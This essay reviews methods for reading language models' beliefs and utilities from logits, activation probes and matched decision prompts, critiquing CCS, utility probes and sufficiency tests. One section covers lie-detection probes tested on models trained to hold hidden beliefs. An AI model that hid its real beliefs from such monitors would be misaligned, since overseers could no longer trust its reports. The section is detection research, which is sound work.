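Before a model prints "A" or "B", it computes a logit for each letter from the activations in its layers. Reading these logits is faster than estimating them by counting the model's answers. Some researchers treat the logits or activations as the model's own utilities or beliefs, which they can then observe instead of inferring.

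### Softmax as a random utility model

Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster base *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* on a mathematical fact about softmax. Imagine a chooser who adds random noise to the logit uᵢ of every token and picks the token with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Each εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). This chooser picks each token with the same probability as softmax at temperature τ.

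To prove this, note that token i wins if every other token's noise εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Let t = exp(−εᵢ). For a given t, the probability that token j loses to token i is exp(−t × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). The draws are independent, so we multiply these probabilities together. We then average over t, which has the density exp(−t):

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula.

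The proof works for any logits, including those of a program that uses softmax to sort photographs into cats and dogs, although nobody would say that the program prefers cats. Softmax guarantees that a random utility model will fit, so the fit is not evidence of preferences.

Logits from a single prompt are also coherent in two ways by construction. They are numbers, so ranking options by them cannot produce a cycle. The odds of choosing a over b are exp((u_a − u_b)/τ), which doesn't depend on any third option. Economists call this second property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under it, if a diner orders fish twice as often as steak, adding tofu to the menu leaves that ratio at 2 to 1.

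But the network computes new logits for each prompt, so adding a third option may change the difference between the logits for the first two. Testing whether logits behave like utilities therefore requires comparing them across prompts, as Buchanan and Foster do in their tests.

### Choosing between portfolios

They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option". For the seven models with public weights they read the logits of the labels, and for most of the other five they estimated probabilities from repeated samples. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six properties:

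| Property | What earns a high score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nearly all the probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more probable | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, a beats c | 0.857–1.000 |
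| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, it goes from losing to winning against a fixed one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

The transitivity scores are evidence of a ranking. The test counts only triples in which the first two comparisons point the same way, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5. But the test is fairly easy, because each portfolio is just a pair of numbers, and a model that applied any fixed formula to them would pass.

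The continuity test is much weaker. It moves in steps from a portfolio that the model ranks below the fixed one to a portfolio that it ranks above the fixed one. The model passes as long as its log odds are zero or less at one step and zero or more at another. A model whose log odds jumped from −5 to +5 between neighbouring steps would pass, although continuity is supposed to rule out such jumps.

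Reflexivity is where most models fail. The score for a pair of identical portfolios is

R = 2 / (1 + exp(g))

where g is the size of the gap between the two labels' logits. Qwen 3 8B had an average score of 0.014. For a single prompt with that score, exp(g) = 2/0.014 − 1, or about 142, so g is about 4.95. The model would give one letter a probability of 99.3% and the other 0.7%, although both stand for the same portfolio. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. If logits were simply utilities, these models would strongly prefer a portfolio to itself.

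The effect of an option's position on the logit varies, so the logit can't be treated as a utility plus a fixed bonus for position. When the portfolios differed, position shifted Qwen 3 8B's logit by an average of 0.3 towards the first option in one set of pairs and 1.0 towards the second in another.

The scores for reflexivity and independence also depend on how large a model's logits are. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both, and its logits responded least to differences between portfolios. Gemma 4 31B had the most responsive logits, the lowest independence score and a reflexivity score of zero. Its independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. At ten times the temperature, the same change in its logits would give a score of about 0.86. So these two scores allow a fair comparison of coherence between models only if their logits are first put on a common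 scale.

### What swapping the options removes

To remove the effect of position, Buchanan and Foster present each pair in both orders. Let Δu be the log odds of "A" against "B" in the first order, and Δu′ the same quantity after the portfolios change places. The corrected gap is

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′)

Suppose a model's preference for portfolio x is 1 on this scale, and its bias towards answering "A" is 3. Then Δu = 1 + 3 = 4 when x is option A, and Δu′ = −1 + 3 = 2 when x is option B. The model will probably answer "A" both times, but the corrected gap is ½ (4 − 2) = 1, which equals its preference for x.

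After this correction, two identical portfolios always have a gap of zero, whatever the model does, so the researchers measure reflexivity on the uncorrected logits. They use corrected gaps for monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and independence, so the high transitivity scores apply to gaps averaged over two presentations. A user who asks a model to choose a portfolio normally presents the options only once, so they may get cycles that the correction would remove.

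The paper's appendix shows that position affected some choices between different portfolios, which contradicts the main text's claim that position matters only when the portfolios are exactly the same. The open-weight models chose the same position in both orders 14% of the time when one portfolio had a higher return but also a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had roughly equal fitted utilities. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better in both return and risk.

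The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011, and the paper treats the differences as economically important. But Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the standard wording and 0.00015 when the prompt gave the same figures in a more compact layout. Raising a portfolio's standard deviation from 20% to 30% would lower its utility by 0.0091 × (900 − 400), or about 4.6, under the first estimate and by less than 0.1 under the second. Changing the prompt's wording affected this model's β far more than switching between models did in the main experiment. Gemma 4 31B's estimates varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across the three wordings tested.

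Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045. When they estimated β from portfolio pairs not used in training, they got 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are more than three reported standard errors from their targets, but they are close enough for most purposes, so the method can recover a utility function when the logits contain one. The trained models also did well on most of the six properties, but this isn't evidence that coherence arises by itself, because the training directly penalised cycles, position bias and sensitivity to a third option.

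### From a token's probability to a credence

To read a belief from logits, researchers must also convert scores for tokens into a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street's *Fight Club* example showed how much the result can depend on which words count as "yes". Even for single-letter answers, Buchanan and Foster had to combine the probabilities of several tokens, because Llama 3.1 has seven that read as "A" if one ignores spaces and capitals. For free-form answers, there is no complete list of the wordings that express the same claim.

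Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, avoid listing the wordings. They let the model write freely as a shopper choosing between brands such as Pampers and Huggies, then find the first token that settles the choice. They take the probabilities of all the brands at that point and rescale them to sum to 1. They call the result "model belief" and average it over several runs.

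They prove that, if the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, this average approaches the frequency with which the model chooses each brand. For example, suppose the probability of Pampers after the opening remark is 0.9 in 70% of runs and 0.2 in the other 30%. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the model will also choose Pampers in 69% of runs.

Reading the probabilities is more efficient, because each run yields a number such as 0.9 instead of a single choice. In this example it needs about half as many runs for the same precision, and in one of Sun and Zhang's experiments it reduced the computation by a factor of up to 20. But the proof means that agreement between logits and sampled answers is no evidence that either one measures a credence, because they would agree just as well in a model with no beliefs.

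The probabilities a model writes in its answers, by contrast, need not match its token probabilities, and in Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen they did not. An experimenter who wants to check a credence should therefore compare a written probability with token probabilities or sampled answers. Comparing token probabilities with sampled answers tests very little, because the answers are sampled from those probabilities.

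A probability can also be ambiguous between a belief and a preference. If a model playing a shopper gives Pampers a probability of 0.6, it may be estimating that 60% of shoppers choose Pampers, which would be a belief about the market, or imitating one shopper's slight preference for the brand. Sun and Zhang allow for both interpretations and use "belief" only as a convenient label.

A model may also give an answer that conflicts with information it has. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) began their prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. UnifiedQA was more plausibly continuing the pattern of wrong answers than changing its beliefs, since wrong answers to other questions are no evidence about the next one. If so, its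 activations might still contain the right answers.

### Probes that search for coherence

Burns and colleagues wanted to find those answers without telling a probe which statements are true. They relied on a property of truth, that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
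2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
4. Search for a direction in the space of activations that gives each statement a number p between 0 and 1, such that the following loss is as small as possible on average:

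L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min{p(yes), p(no)}]²

The first term is zero when the two numbers sum to 1. Answering 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. A pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and a pair of 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

If the numbers for "Yes" and "No" then sum to about 1, that is because the researchers searched for a direction in which they do. This part of coherence is built in. Accuracy is not, because the loss contains no information about which answers are correct. Across ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. With the misleading prompts, the probe on UnifiedQA stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. (The loss doesn't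 specify which end of the direction means "true". The researchers used whichever gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.)

These results show that the activations contained information about the right answers even when UnifiedQA's output was wrong, but a direction with a low loss doesn't necessarily represent truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the same criterion. For example, a probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when a question mentions a country, and the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair would sum to 1 with complete confidence, so the loss would be zero, but the values would only indicate which questions mention a country.

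A real probe can only use directions that exist in the model's activations, so it may not be able to find this rule. In practice, it tends to pick up the most prominent feature, which may be whether the statement is true or whether a character in the prompt agrees with it.

The requirement that the numbers sum to 1 contributes surprisingly little to the method's success. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term of the loss alone, using a symmetrical version of the confidence term. They did this for five sets of statements on which the full method works well:

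| Statements about | Both terms | Confidence only | Sum to 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

If the probe uses a direction along which the activations hardly vary, every statement gets a probability of about 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 whatever the statements say. The confidence term makes the probe favour directions with a lot of variation. Truth is often one of those directions, because the two statements in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true. The probe's success therefore depends largely on how the pairs were written. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that even this method needs data with clear positive and negative cases. On other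 data the method did much worse, with an accuracy of 54% on one test of whether a text implies a statement.

Schouten and Bloem propose measuring how far the sums depart from 1 relative to how much the activations vary. Their version is about as accurate and no longer depends on a random starting point. But they note that any yes-or-no feature should pass this kind of test, so a better search for consistency still won't distinguish truth from other features.

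### How such probes have fared since

Researchers still use these probes as measures of belief. For instance, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. That interpretation looks doubtful given recent tests.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with another feature that a method could pick up instead of truth. One dataset consists of statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political stance. The prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method, including CCS, matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. On mathematics problems, adding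 a note that someone agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation had a much smaller effect.

They also mixed mathematics with political opinions about what ought to happen, which have no agreed factual answer. A good measure of belief should give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions, but the methods gave about equally confident scores to both. This is unsurprising for CCS, because its loss rewards a confident answer to every question, even when the model may have no opinion.

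Other methods that search for coherence can be more accurate than CCS. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this method was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. The method still selects labels for coherence, so the evidence that it finds truth is its accuracy, which researchers can measure only where they already know the answers.

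Lie detection should be an ideal use for a probe that measures belief, since a liar says one thing and believes another, but testing such a probe requires models whose beliefs are known. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney acknowledges that this is partly an artefact, because the study had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. This is a minor case of the circularity in CCS, and the judge might therefore do worse on beliefs that models don't write down.

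Role-play makes it unclear which beliefs a probe should measure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to tell true answers from false ones, especially when both came from the same character. Comparing answers from one character keeps a probe from succeeding just by detecting a difference in prompts. A probe that fails this test may be inaccurate, or it may be tracking what the character believes. Interpreting the result therefore requires first deciding whether the character's beliefs count as the model's.

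### Probes for utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside their models. They trained a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of a Thurstonian utility for each of the 500 outcomes from the model's activations. They trained the probe on the same forced choices they had already used to fit utilities directly. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the direct fit. They call this direct evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

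The probe could have failed, since the activations might not have contained the information in a form that a linear probe can read. But its success can't confirm that the fitted numbers are utilities, because the researchers trained it on the choices that produced those numbers. If the forced choices measure how cheerful the sentences sound, the probe will learn to predict cheerfulness.

A layer of a large model usually has thousands of activations, so the probe has more adjustable weights than there are outcomes. It can therefore usually fit any set of scores for 500 outcomes, even random ones. Predicting preferences between new pairs of the same outcomes would then show little more than that the probe fit its training data. A more demanding test would leave some outcomes out of training and check whether the probe ranks them correctly.

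### Four standards for a belief

Truth probes and utility probes have a common weakness, which is that success at whatever a probe was trained to do is weak evidence that it has found a belief or a desire. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for beliefs, each of which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

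- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, works for combinations such as "A and B", and doesn't change when the wording does.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, in producing its output.

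They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, and on those "true" nearly always coincides with "accepted by scientists" or "believed by most Westerners". The last two properties can also be coherent. What a standard adds therefore depends on how the researchers found the probe:

| Probe | What its training rewards | What can still test it |
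|---|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements | Accuracy on statements like those | Coherence, uniformity, use |
| CCS | "Yes" and "No" summing to 1, with confidence | Accuracy, other kinds of coherence, uniformity, use |
| Utility probe | Agreement with forced choices | Other kinds of choice, use |

Researchers have used the independent standards to find failures in probes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes by Azaria and Mitchell that were trained only on statements without the word "not" and were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements in earlier work, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated examples.

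The evidence for uniformity is mixed but may be improving. Marks and Tegmark earlier found different directions for closely related statements, such as positive and negative ones about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for positive statements and the general direction for truth become more alike in more capable models. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It gave the safe commands a higher score 87% of the time in Llama 3.1 70B and 67% of the time in the 8B version, compared with 50% for guessing. The 70B result is hard to explain unless the two subjects share some feature. But probes trained this way also followed politics instead of accuracy on the fact-checking data, so the shared feature need not be truth.

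Use is the only one of the four standards that requires the model to do something with the representation. Researchers can test it by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing the output, as Marks and Tegmark did while asking a model whether a statement was true. A change in the answer would show that the direction affects the answer, but a direction that only controlled whether the model says "True" would also pass this test.

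Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at advice instead. If a user says that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, a model should ordinarily recommend the umbrella. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper. Changing a direction that only controls whether the model says "True" should not affect the recommendation. This prediction assumes that the model is trying to help, since a model that wanted the user to get wet would give different advice based on the same belief. Researchers who can't edit the activations can try to change the belief with evidence, then check whether the advice changes in the same way.

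## Tests of belief that assume less about the agent

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a belief without looking inside the model, by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another. But many pairs of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices, so any decision may seem consistent with any stated probability unless the experimenter assumes something about what the model values.

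*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that some combinations of stated probabilities and decisions are impossible for a roughly rational agent, no matter what it values.

### Two conditions that hold for any utility function

The researchers record three things about each patient: the model's stated probability p that the patient is ill, the action the model chooses, and whether the patient really is ill, which the model never learns. They then ask whether a near-rational agent with credence p could make the same choices.

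They define a near-rational agent as one that chooses action a with probability q_a, where these probabilities maximise

Σ q_a × EU(a) − C(q)

EU(a) is the expected utility of the action given the agent's credence, and C is a convex penalty that usually makes the agent's choices partly random. If C is Σ q_a log q_a, this gives the softmax formula, so an agent choosing between actions with expected utilities of 1 and 0 takes the better one 73% of the time. Other penalties describe an agent reluctant to depart from its habitual policy, or one that prepares for the worst case. The definition also covers every random utility model, including the one researchers used to fit costs to medical decisions.

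The utility of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the patient's description. Without this restriction, any behaviour would maximise some utility function, just as any move would be optimal for a chess player who values whatever move she makes.

Two conditions follow. The first, sufficiency, is that among patients with the same stated probability, the action must carry no further information about who is ill. A near-rational agent's choices depend on the patient only through its credence, so once the credence is fixed, they vary only through random noise, which is unrelated to who is ill. The credence need not be accurate. If 60% of the patients given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be ill, the condition still holds as long as the figure is 60% for every action. It also holds for agents that violate expected utility theory by exaggerating small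 probabilities or by weighing losses more heavily than gains.

Sufficiency isn't enough, because a program that stated random numbers and took random actions would satisfy it. The second condition, monotonicity, therefore requires choices to move steadily with the stated probability. If there are only two actions, the one that is better suited to illness must not become less frequent as the probability rises. With three actions the rule has to be more complicated, since an agent may defer most often at middling probabilities. Each action gets a weight for how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy, and the average weight of the chosen actions must rise with the stated probability. Here is an invented example with weights of 0 for ruling the illness out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it:

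| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The experimenter doesn't know the real weights, so a computer searches for any set of weights that makes the average rise. The data violate the condition only if no such set exists.

The paper's main theorem is that these two conditions are all that such data can test. If both hold, some near-rational agent that really has the stated credences would produce exactly the same pattern of statements, actions and outcomes. The proof constructs this agent. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and some penalty make the observed choice frequencies optimal at each stated probability, and the agent draws its actions with those frequencies. Its actions carry no information about the patient beyond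 p, and by sufficiency neither do the model's, so the data can't distinguish the two. To reject the stated probabilities, a critic would then need another kind of data or an assumption about the agent's utilities.

### Results on four medical tasks

The researchers applied both tests to the same four models and four diagnostic tasks as in the study of fitted costs. For each task they sampled 200 patients and repeated every question five times. The prompts gave no costs and no decision rule.

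Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, according to a statistical test for leftover information. To measure how much was left over, the researchers trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the stated probability and the model's action. The table shows how much the second program reduced the squared error compared with the first, and the number of tasks on which choices were clearly and strictly monotone.

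| Model | Average reduction in error | Range across tasks | Strictly monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% | 3 of 4 |

For three of the models, the stated probability left out little on average, except on heart disease. The two measures also disagree more than they should. Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 combinations, and for DeepSeek-R1 on infant crying it made them slightly worse. Either the prediction program missed some information, or the statistical test rejects sufficiency too easily. The evidence that models' actions reveal more than their statements is therefore solid for about half of the combinations.

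Choices were strictly monotone in nine combinations and violated monotonicity in one, Llama on childhood fever. The other six were consistent with the weaker condition that the average weight never falls, which is all the theorem requires. No model was strictly monotone on diabetes. This is unsurprising if a model defers almost every time, as some did in the study of fitted costs, because its choices then hardly vary.

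Nine passes out of 16 is well above what chance would produce, although three of the nine only just passed. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and were free to pick the weights after seeing the data. If the three actions' shares differed between the groups only by chance, each group would be a random point in a plane. Changing the weights is equivalent to viewing the five points from a different direction, which can put them in 20 of the 120 possible orders. Some set of weights would therefore produce a rising pattern about one time in six.

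Leftover information may also reflect what the model values rather than what it believes, but the method rules this out by definition. Suppose a model's stated probabilities give too little weight to age, so that among patients given a 0.3 probability of illness, the older ones are ill more often. If the model orders more tests for older patients because it knows they are at greater risk, its stated probability leaves out part of its belief. But it might order them because it considers a missed diagnosis worse in an older patient. Its actions would be the same in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that no observation can distinguish them. They choose to count anything that predicts illness as part of the belief.

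They also tested whether the stated probabilities agree with one another. Under the law of iterated expectation, an agent's credence must equal the average of the credences it would have after learning the answer to some further question, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of having an abnormal heartbeat, and puts the chance of heart disease at 50% with the abnormality and 20% without. It should then put the overall chance of heart disease at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. All four models typically broke this law by much more than a program trained on the true probabilities did, and none was consistently better than the others. A model that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

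### A real belief, noisily reported

The test of sufficiency treats the number a model writes down as exactly its credence, but the same model gives different numbers when asked again. Across the 16 combinations, repeated answers about the same patient had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, which is enough to make even a model with good beliefs fail the test.

Imagine a model that has a credence of 0.2 in illness for 100 patients and 0.6 for another 100. Both credences are accurate, and the model orders a test whenever its credence is above one half. Half of the time it reports its credence correctly, and the other half it writes "0.4". These are the patients for whom it writes 0.4:

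| | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Tested | 0 | 50 |
| Ill | 10 | 30 |

The model stated the same probability for all these patients, but 60% of those it tests are ill, compared with 20% of those it doesn't test. The stated probability therefore fails the sufficiency test, even though the model has a definite belief about every patient and acts on it without mistakes.

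So a failure shows that the report is an incomplete summary of whatever guides the decision. It doesn't show that there is no belief to report. Noise can also account for some of the incoherence between stated probabilities, since a model whose answers wander by 0.10 would break the law of iterated expectation even if the answers wandered around coherent values. Zhu and Griffiths connected models' incoherent judgements with theories of this type, in which people estimate a probability by drawing a few samples from a coherent underlying one. In support, they found that repeated judgements vary most when they are near the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1, as the results of a small sample would. (The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because numbers near the ends of any bounded scale have less room to vary.)

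### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder build noise into their method. They treat a belief as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and ask whether one number per case can predict a model's answers to many different questions.

The study used three kinds of cases. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a certain player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions will produce the higher average response. There were 500 cases of each kind, and nine models answered 16 questions about each case, every time in a new conversation.

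Three of the questions ask about the probability directly, as a number, as a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, with no rule attached. The remaining 12 come in matched sets of three:

| Prompt | What a risk-neutral agent compares | Says yes when |
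|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p with 1/3 | p ≥ 1/3 |
| A bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 2p with 1 − p | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Missing the disease costs twice as much as a needless screening | 2p with 1 − p | p ≥ 1/3 |

The other sets use ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

To relate the answers to the latent number z, which lies between 0 and 1, Smolin and Wilder use a simple curve. For each yes-or-no question,

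log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

where α and β are fitted separately for each question and β must be positive. The model is as likely to say yes as no when the log odds of z equal −α/β. With β = 3 and α = 2.08, for instance, the switch comes at z = 1/3. The chance of a yes is 11% at z = 0.2 and 89% at z = 0.5. A larger β would make the switch sharper. For the written probability, the curve is a bell or a slope on the scale from 0 to 1 whose average is z, and this ties z to the scale of probabilities.

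Monotonicity is built in because β must be positive, but the data can refute the claim that one number is enough. If a model relied mainly on a patient's age when deciding about screening, but mainly on weight when considering a bet, no single number could predict both answers.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance. For pairs of patients where the model chose to screen only one, concordance is how often the prediction gives that patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing would score 0.5.

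For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The less capable models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers and allowing more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models, which is good evidence that one number per case is enough for these questions.

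A harder test was to predict a kind of question that the curves had never been fitted to. For this Smolin and Wilder used a single curve for all 12 matched questions:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of the threshold)

They fitted α and β to two of the three wordings, say thresholds and bets, and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted the curve to two subjects and predicted the third, using answers about kidneys and werewolves to predict answers about survey experiments. When both the wording and the subject were new, the predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for weaker ones.

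The fitted curves also show framing effects. If a model treats the three wordings as the same decision, it should switch from no to yes at the same z in each. The weaker models switched at different values, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent screening. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since an agent that dislikes risk might do the same. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared, and the switches came close to the thresholds the prompts implied.

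The latent number also does well on the test that the stated probabilities failed. Smolin and Wilder measured how much a decision reveals about the truth once z is known. For highly capable models, the result was below 5% of the base rate. For kidney disease, which 18% of the test patients had, a value of 5% would mean that learning the model's decision changes the estimated chance of disease by less than two percentage points on average. This fits the suggestion that some of the earlier failures came from noisy reports, but it doesn't prove it, because the models and tasks were different and each z was estimated partly from the decision being checked.

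The methods make different assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|
| The written probability is exactly the credence | Assumed | Not needed, but the noise must have a certain form |
| Higher credence favours the action that suits the event | Tested | Built in |
| One number contains everything relevant | Tested against the truth | Tested against the other answers, and roughly against the truth |
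| Utility depends only on the action and the event | Assumed | Assumed |
| Separate conversations share one belief | Assumed | Assumed at first, then tested |
| Credences obey the probability axioms | Tested separately, and violated | Untested |

The last row is easy to miss. All 16 questions are about the same event, and none asks how likely the patient is to be healthy or offers a bet on that. A model that gave a probability of 0.6 to disease and 0.6 to health could therefore get a perfect score.

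### Beliefs of a model and beliefs of one conversation

The fifth row matters because the models were prompted to reason before answering, so each of the 16 answers about a patient followed different reasoning. Reasoning that focuses on the patient's age may lead to a different credence than reasoning that focuses on the absence of diabetes.

To measure how much of the variation comes from the reasoning, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases of each kind and had a model reason about each one five times, without asking it for a number. They then made five copies of each conversation and asked for a probability in every copy. If the reasoning affects the answer, answers from copies of one conversation should be more alike than answers from different conversations about the same case. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the answers about a given case. If the answers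 about one patient had a standard deviation of 0.14, holding the reasoning fixed would reduce it to about 0.10.

They then asked all 16 questions in copies of the same conversations. Answers predicted other answers from the same conversation better than answers from a different conversation about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But predictions between conversations were still usually well above chance. So a model has a general tendency to judge a given patient as high or low risk, and each instance also develops its own view. The z from the main experiment mostly measures the general tendency, because each answer it is based on came from a different instance.

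*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses what should count as the owner of such a belief. One candidate is a single conversation, in which later tokens draw on the model's earlier processing through its attention mechanism. The others are a persona, or character the model adopts, within one conversation and a persona that recurs across many. Smolin and Wilder suggest comparing how well the answers agree within each candidate. If a recurring persona is the owner, answers from two conversations with the same persona should agree more closely than answers from two conversations in which the same model adopts different personas. Their own experiment varied only the reasoning, so it bears on the conversation as a candidate but not on personas.

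The clustering might also seem too easy to produce. If the reasoning ends with "the disease is fairly unlikely", all five copies can read that sentence and answer accordingly. Asking for a number only after the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One could reply that beliefs formed by reasoning are supposed to work this way, as when someone relies on notes made earlier. Even so, the experiment shows that the text guides the later answers but leaves open whether any belief exists apart from the text.

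Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points while it reasoned about its next move on the grid, and forced it to choose at once. The probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average, and typically stopped changing about halfway through, long before the model stated a decision. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed the transplanted text.

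They also asked the model about its surroundings at some of these points. It became more certain as its choice settled, but individual changes of belief didn't consistently explain changes in the preferred move. In three cases they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but chose to walk into it anyway. So a number that predicts the model's final answers well may not explain how the model arrived at them. However, GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and Smolin and Wilder would expect such a model to be less coherent than the best ones.

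### A risk score that follows instructions

A sceptic could accept all of Smolin and Wilder's predictions but interpret the results differently. On this reading, a capable model has learned to estimate risks, as an ordinary statistical program might, and applies whatever rule the prompt supplies to its estimate. The latent number is then a risk score, and the consistency across prompts shows only that the model follows instructions and can do simple algebra.

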